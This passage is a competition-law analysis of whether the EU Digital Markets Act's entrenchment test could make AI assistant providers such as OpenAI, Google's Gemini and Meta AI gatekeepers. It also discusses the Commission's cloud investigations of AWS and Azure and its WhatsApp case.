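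Developers' dependence varies with what they build. A company that sends text to a model through an API and gets text back can connect to a second model fairly easily, although it has to retest its product. An application built to run inside ChatGPT is closer to the iPad case, in which developers wrote for no more than two tablet systems because each needed separate software. CERRE expects that if businesses must adapt their services to each agent, they will likewise adapt to a few popular ones, and users will follow. Kowalski and colleagues had made a similar point about plug-ins, which add outside services to a chatbot. ICLE's observation that users of a model gain little from one another does not rebut this argument, because here users and businesses attract each other.

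The Commission would also need a measure of OpenAI's scale. The 2024 brief suggested counting users, interactions, API calls or tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), because revenue was a poor measure in a young industry. Of these figures, OpenAI has to publish only the monthly user counts required by the DSA for Europe. These cannot be used to calculate market share because they exclude conversations without a web search and do not measure how often people return.

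### The case that rivals can still challenge

Partnerships have given new developers access to the chips and cloud capacity they lacked, and ICLE notes that investors have funded them on an unprecedented scale. A company with several well-funded rivals does not seem immune to challenge.

Point (c) concerns OpenAI's position with users, and people do not change assistants every time a better model appears. The number of Europeans using ChatGPT search grew by about a sixth between its last two reports. If that number kept growing while other companies had better models, it would be evidence of entrenchment, since users would be staying for some reason other than quality. A shrinking audience would be OpenAI's best rebuttal evidence.

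Changes in how developers build models help rivals more directly. Kowalski and colleagues described a race to make smaller models that run on a phone without an internet connection. ICLE adds that, as competition authorities have acknowledged, smaller datasets and synthetic data (data that AI models generate) reduce the need for proprietary data and computing power. A newcomer can also start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Training the next leading model is still expensive, and these changes don't bring a newcomer any users. But a model somewhat behind the best is good enough for many everyday uses, so the remaining barrier there is mostly reaching people.

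Established companies can reach users quickly. Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, an option ordinary start-ups do not have. A small developer can get similar reach if a larger company builds the developer's model into an established product, but Kowalski and colleagues warn that the larger company might use its control over distribution to shut out competitors.

OpenAI also could not rely much on competition from Gemini or Meta AI, because the General Court gave little weight to competition from other gatekeepers in TikTok's case. This is an odd result, since those gatekeepers are the companies best able to take ChatGPT's users. OpenAI would have to point instead to Anthropic, the open-weight developers and other companies that are not designated gatekeepers. ByteDance's appeal challenges the court's treatment of competition between gatekeepers, so the Court of Justice's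 ruling could matter a good deal to OpenAI.

ICLE also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have risen as they did if the established companies could simply have carried their dominance into AI. Their rise is good evidence that the field was open when they entered, but weaker evidence that it remains open to the next entrant, who would face them as well as Google. ICLE also wrote that most of the large technology companies did not appear to be serious competitors in foundation models, which, if true, would leave OpenAI with fewer rivals.

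ICLE offers no figures on how many Europeans use several assistants for the same tasks (multi-homing) or how many have switched from one to another, and the Commission would need both. Even widespread multi-homing might not rule out an entrenched position for OpenAI, because the General Court found it compatible with dependence on TikTok. From public evidence, the Commission could easily show that ChatGPT is large and growing, but it would struggle to show that a better assistant could not displace it. The case against Anthropic is even weaker, because its recent success is among the best evidence that OpenAI can be challenged.

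### Acting on a position yet to come

Under the foreseeability limb, the Commission would not have to prove that OpenAI is entrenched today. But the company must already have a significant impact on the internal market and be an important gateway, so the limb cannot apply to a promising start-up with few business users.

The Act does not say how long the "near future" is. A period much beyond three years would make little sense, because a company that kept its users for that long would normally meet the presumption anyway. One or two years seems more natural and fits the Act's requirement that the Commission look for new gatekeepers at least once a year. The iPad decision gives some indication of how the Commission forecasts. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) reports that the Commission found the number of iPad users close to the threshold and expected it to rise in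 the near future. However, the Commission used this to support a finding that Apple was already entrenched, not to apply the foreseeability limb.

Recital 25 names high growth rates and market capitalisation as particularly relevant signs of future entrenchment. OpenAI fits this description, with more than sixteen times as many European search users as two years ago, but so would a fast-growing company in a fiercely contested market. Investors also value several AI developers highly at once, which may reflect the market size they expect more than which company they expect to win. The Commission would still need to explain why growth would lead to a position that rivals cannot challenge, and the best candidate explanations are users' stored history and the applications that attract them.

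In such a case, Article 17(4) lets the Commission choose from only nine duties and impose only those needed to stop the company from becoming entrenched "by unfair means". The most relevant is Article 6(9), which would let people take their data to another service free of charge and so address the lock-in created by stored history. Article 6(10) would give businesses access to the data that their own use of the service generates, and Article 6(13) would forbid unreasonable conditions for ending a contract. Article 6(7), on access to the technical features of an operating system or virtual assistant, could help makers of connected products.

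If the Commission designated OpenAI only because it expected the company to gain an entrenched and durable position, it could not impose several duties that would matter for an AI assistant. It could not ban OpenAI from ranking its own services first, make it share search data, or stop it from using business customers' data to compete with them. The omission of the ban on self-preferencing is surprising, because Recital 27 says early duties should include some that prevent a company from extending its power into other services.

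The argument for acting early is that some markets tip. Once enough users and businesses have settled on one service, others have more reason to join it, and a later order to open it to competitors may achieve little. Recital 26 therefore supports intervention "before the market tips irreversibly". Portability, for example, works better while people are still choosing an assistant and have only short histories to move.

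For OpenAI, however, the limb might save little time. If the Commission opened a market investigation in January 2027, it would aim to finish in January 2028, which is when the presumption could first apply. The limb would be more useful if ChatGPT failed the business-user threshold on a technicality, or if a company were several years behind OpenAI in reaching the user numbers. In 2025, CERRE saw no immediate need for the limb but warned that this could change very quickly.

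ICLE's worry about discouraging experiments applies to early designation too. The concern is greater in this market because OpenAI is also one of the most serious challengers Google Search has faced, and rules that slowed it down could protect Google, the older gatekeeper. In TikTok's case, neither the Commission nor the General Court was willing to weigh the same risk. Article 17(4) leaves more room to consider it, since the Commission must ask which duties are necessary and could impose data portability alone. Even that could also help Google, because a user leaving ChatGPT could take their history to Gemini as easily as to a start-up.

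## AI services of companies that are already gatekeepers

Google's Gemini models reach Europeans through Google Search, where they generate answers above the list of links, and through a separate Gemini app. Google Search is a designated service under the DMA, so Google's duties for Search extend to the AI answers, and the Commission does not have to show that the answers hold an entrenched position of their own. If an AI answer about hotels in Lisbon favoured a booking tool that Google owns, the ban on self-preferencing in Article 6(5) would apply just as it does to a list of links. The Gemini app is not a designated service, so the Commission would have to establish that it is a core platform service and add it to Google's designated services before the DMA's duties applied to it.

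### Where one service ends and another begins

*Generative AI in Check* (2024), a Wolters Kluwer blog post by the competition-law scholar Ribera Martínez, describes three ways the DMA could reach generative AI. Legislators could add generative AI to the list of core platform services. The Commission could apply the existing duties to AI features inside designated services. The Commission could also treat an AI product as a search engine, a virtual assistant or a cloud service, on the principle that the same rules should apply whatever technology performs a function. Ribera Martínez recommends interpreting the Act more intensively before amending it, which would save years.

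Applying existing duties to built-in features is the quickest of these options, but it is complicated because a language model writes one answer instead of ranking results. A hotel can see that it came fortieth in traditional search results, but it learns nothing about why a model left it out of an answer. Ribera Martínez concludes that the Commission would have to work out what transparent and fair ranking means for such answers.

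Ribera Martínez thought in 2024 that stand-alone chatbots did not yet qualify as virtual assistants, because legislators had in mind software that controls physical devices. That reading seems too narrow, since the definition also covers software that gives access to other services.

The Act's annex on counting users is the best guide to whether something is a feature or a separate service. Two integrated services still count as distinct if they belong to different categories or if people use them for different purposes. The table applies that test to four products, though the Commission has not ruled on any of them.

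| AI product | Where people find it | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers in Google Search | On the results page | Part of Google Search |
| Gemini app | In its own app and website | Distinct service |
| Microsoft Copilot | In its own app and in Windows | The app is distinct; features that operate Windows may be part of Windows |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Inside the messaging app | Probably distinct |

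Meta AI is the hardest of the four to classify. It sits inside WhatsApp, a designated service, but people use WhatsApp to write to each other and Meta AI to get questions answered. The annex therefore supports treating Meta AI as a distinct service. Meta's critics would gain little from treating it as part of WhatsApp, because the duties that apply to WhatsApp mostly concern messaging.

The boundary also gives companies some control over which rules apply. When someone asks Google Search for a good dentist, the search generates data that Google must share with rival search engines. If the same person asks the Gemini app, the duty does not apply unless the Commission treats the app as part of Search or designates it separately. Article 13 forbids a company from splitting up a service to stay under the thresholds, but it is not clear that a company does so when it launches a new product and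 its users gradually move there.

The Act still affects a gatekeeper's distinct AI service. Under Article 5(2), Google needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from Search with data from the Gemini app. Under Article 6(3), it must let people change the Android settings that steer them to its own products. These duties attach to Search and Android, so they apply whether or not anyone has shown that Gemini is entrenched.

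### Whether a gatekeeper's new service must be entrenched too

If the Commission decided that the Gemini app was a virtual assistant, it would have to settle whether the app needs an entrenched position of its own, a point on which the Act is inconsistent.

Article 3(1)(c) requires that the company itself enjoy an entrenched and durable position "in its operations". The Commission made that finding for Google when it designated the company a gatekeeper in 2023. Article 3(9) requires the Commission to list each of a gatekeeper's core platform services that is individually an important gateway, and does not mention entrenchment. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore add the Gemini app after one year above the user thresholds, even if rivals could easily displace it.

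Article 3(3) suggests that a gatekeeper's further service must meet the durability condition as well as the gateway condition. It obliges the gatekeeper to notify the service once it meets the thresholds for both point (b) and point (c), which takes three years. The wait would make little sense if only the gateway condition mattered. But the drafters do not seem to have followed this rule throughout, because Article 14(3) requires a gatekeeper that buys another company to report any additional service that meets the point (b) thresholds, even if it does not meet the point (c) threshold.

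The Commission has examined entrenchment service by service. When it added the iPad's operating system to Apple's list, it explained why rival tablets could not break into the market, although Apple was already a gatekeeper for the iPhone. It took the same approach in its preliminary findings on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, announced in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026). It relied on the companies' existing designations to show their significant impact on the internal market, but for point (c) it made a fresh finding that both appear to hold an entrenched position in the EU cloud sector.

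The Commission did not explain in that announcement whether it considers the fresh finding a legal requirement or a precaution. The finding is a sensible precaution even if the law does not require it, because a company's entrenched position in phone software is weak evidence about its position in a new market, and a designation without the finding would invite a court challenge.

The choice matters for equal treatment, the EU law principle that comparable cases must be treated alike unless there is an objective reason to distinguish them. Suppose the Gemini app and a new independent assistant both first cross the user thresholds in 2027. On the literal reading, the Commission could list Gemini in early 2028, but the presumption could not apply to the independent company until early 2030. Google would object that the two products compete for the same people. The Commission could answer that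 only Gemini comes from the company that controls Android. That difference is real, but it would justify faster action only if Google used Android to favour Gemini.

Examining each service separately removes that two-year gap but still favours the gatekeeper. Google could cite ChatGPT, a large rival from a company that is not a gatekeeper, as evidence that Gemini's position is contestable. After TikTok's case, OpenAI could get little credit for competition from Gemini, which belongs to a gatekeeper. The Commission could therefore reach different verdicts on two assistants with similar numbers of users. Google's defence would weaken if the Commission designated OpenAI.

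The lighter regime in Article 17(4) may work in the other direction, favouring newcomers over existing gatekeepers. It is available to a company that "does not yet enjoy" an entrenched position in its operations. OpenAI could qualify, but Google arguably could not, even for a new assistant, because it already has such a position elsewhere. That difference is easier to defend, since the lighter duties exist to spare companies that do not yet have an entrenched position anywhere.

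### The cloud investigations

The investigations of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure are the Commission's fullest application of the entrenchment test to a market that AI is changing. The Commission opened them on 18 November 2025 and issued preliminary findings on 25 June 2026. Neither service meets the quantitative thresholds, so the Commission has to prove its case using the factors in Article 3(8).

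The Commission's evidence of a lasting position is that AWS and Azure, the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, have led the market for many years. The Taiwanese news report *歐盟擬將 AWS、Azure 列為守門人 數位市場法案劍指高額雲端資料傳輸費* (葉, 2026) cites figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group that put the pair's share of EU cloud infrastructure revenue at more than 65 per cent. The European providers OVHcloud, Hetzner and Scaleway have about 15 per cent between them. The Commission also found that AWS and Azure's capacity and investment seemed to have significantly outpaced their competitors'.

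Long leadership shows that a position is durable but not why rivals have failed to take it, which the Commission explains by lock-in and high switching costs. A retailer that has built its stock system around Amazon's databases has to rewrite software and retrain staff before it can leave, and it may also pay to take its data out. 葉 puts Amazon's charge at 9 cents per gigabyte, so moving 50 terabytes would cost around $4,500. For a large customer, that is trivial compared with the cost of rewriting software, which suggests that the fees get more attention than they deserve as a source of entrenchment.

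In new findings on AI, the Commission considers that the companies' AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. It adds that AI is greatly increasing demand for cloud services, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep a large share of the extra demand within their own ecosystems. For instance, a bank that wants to run a particular model on its customer records has a reason to choose a cloud that offers the model, and then to keep its other systems there.

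This matters beyond cloud computing because a new technology is often rivals' best chance to displace an established company. If customers spend their AI budgets mainly with the cloud providers they already use, AI will strengthen those providers' positions. The Commission's announcement gave no figures for each company's share of new demand. The Commission will need them for its final decisions, because a company that held two-thirds of the old market but wins only half of new demand is losing market share.

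A Microsoft spokesperson objected that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini, as Foo reported in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules* (2026). If Gemini is winning customers for Google's cloud, AI does move business between providers, and Azure's position is less secure than the Commission thinks. The reasoning in TikTok's case would weaken this argument, because Google is also a gatekeeper, although not for cloud computing.

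Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute agrees with Microsoft on the treatment of Google, although the institute has long campaigned for the designation of both services. In the institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, he warned that leaving out Google's cloud could give it an unfair advantage and do little for alternatives to the three largest providers.

Amazon replied that the Commission had disregarded the range of cloud services available to European customers. It also argued that the DMA would duplicate the Data Act, an EU law that already regulates switching between clouds. Amazon has a point about fees, because the Data Act bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. But the Data Act alone cannot spare customers the work of rewriting software, so some lock-in would remain.

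Before the findings came out, 葉 reports, Amazon had made the broader objection that a cloud service does not stand between businesses and end users in the way the DMA requires. This objection concerns the gateway condition. The Act lists cloud computing by name, so legislators evidently thought a cloud service could be a gateway, but the Commission still has to prove it for each one. An AI developer that sells its models to other companies through an API could make the same objection.

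Outages in October 2025 helped prompt the investigations. According to 葉, an AWS outage affected at least 113 services and an Azure outage disrupted Heathrow Airport. These outages show how much depends on the two clouds, but they provide little evidence of whether customers could move to another.

Designating cloud services could bring some AI models under the Act indirectly. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude through AWS, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure. If the Commission treated these model services as part of the designated cloud services, Amazon's and Microsoft's duties would cover them without any finding about the models themselves. Customers who bought Claude from Amazon would then have DMA protections that customers who bought the same model from Anthropic would lack.

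The effect of those protections is uncertain. Ribera Martínez argued in 2024 that none of the Act's duties specifically addressed the problems of the cloud market. The Commission has acknowledged the concern by opening a third investigation, to assess whether the existing duties work for cloud services.

The twelve-month target for both investigations passed on 18 November 2026. Bloomberg had reported in October that the Commission planned to designate both services that month. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported on 6 December that two unnamed sources had told Reuters designation was coming, but that the Commission had not confirmed it.

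### Carrying power into AI

An existing gatekeeper can give its assistant advantages that no start-up can buy, and the Commission has begun to act on some of them without designating any assistant. In January 2026, it opened two proceedings on Google, one on its search data and the other on the Android features that its own AI services use. Article 6(7) entitles other companies to free and equally effective access to such features. The Commission opened both proceedings to clarify Google's duties and did not accuse it of a breach.

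The Android proceeding bears directly on entrenchment. If only Gemini could wake at a spoken command, read the screen and act inside other apps, a rival with a better model would still offer a worse assistant. This is the kind of barrier that recital 32 describes. If Google opens those features to everyone, the Commission will find it harder to argue later that Gemini's position on Android phones is entrenched. Successful enforcement of the Android duties could therefore make designating Gemini unnecessary.

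WhatsApp presents a similar problem, but the Commission has used ordinary competition law there. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. The Commission opened an investigation that December. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order interim measures, which apply while a case continues. Meta answered that people can reach AI assistants through app stores, websites and devices, and that WhatsApp's business interface is not an important route to them.

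The DMA offered no easy basis for this case, even though WhatsApp is a designated service. WhatsApp's duty to connect with other messaging services does not extend to chatbots. The duty in Article 6(12) to give businesses access on fair terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission must instead prove under Article 102 that Meta is dominant and has abused its position. That takes more evidence than applying a DMA duty, but it does not require showing that Meta AI is entrenched or popular.

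Gatekeepers can also expand in AI by buying developers. Article 14 requires them to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies, including those too small for an ordinary merger review. The Commission can use these notifications to spot a gatekeeper that is building a position through many small purchases. But the duty applies only when a gatekeeper gains control, and many of the most important AI deals have been investments or partnerships that leave the developer formally independent. A count of notified acquisitions would therefore understate the gatekeepers' reach. It would also be poor evidence of entrenchment on its own, since a company that is behind in AI has as much reason to buy developers as one that is ahead.

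### Bundling as a way to challenge the leader

Building an assistant into a popular product can also increase competition. ChatGPT had a long head start, and many people will not install a second assistant if the first one is adequate. Google can put Gemini on phones they already own, and Meta can add its assistant to WhatsApp. If some of them switch or use both, ChatGPT's position becomes less secure. A rule that kept gatekeepers from integrating their assistants could protect the leading independent developer from its strongest rivals.

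Bundling does not guarantee success. Microsoft added an AI assistant to Bing, and usage barely rose. This weakens the assumption that a gatekeeper's assistant will automatically gain the market position of the product it is built into. But Bing was a small search engine, so its results are a poor guide to what Google can do with Android.

The argument supports integration much better than it supports exclusion. Meta can challenge ChatGPT by putting Meta AI in WhatsApp without removing other assistants. Google can build Gemini into Android and still let competitors use the same features. Requiring gatekeepers to give such access preserves the challenge to ChatGPT and also gives smaller developers a chance against both companies. A gatekeeper that must share each new feature has less reason to build it, but this drawback is smaller than that of a ban on bundling.

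To decide whether a bundled assistant is itself entrenched, the Commission would need to know how people behave once they have it. If most of them try Gemini but keep using ChatGPT for important tasks, Gemini has wide distribution but a weak position. If they stop looking for alternatives, even when better ones are easy to get, the Commission would have the beginnings of a case under point (c).
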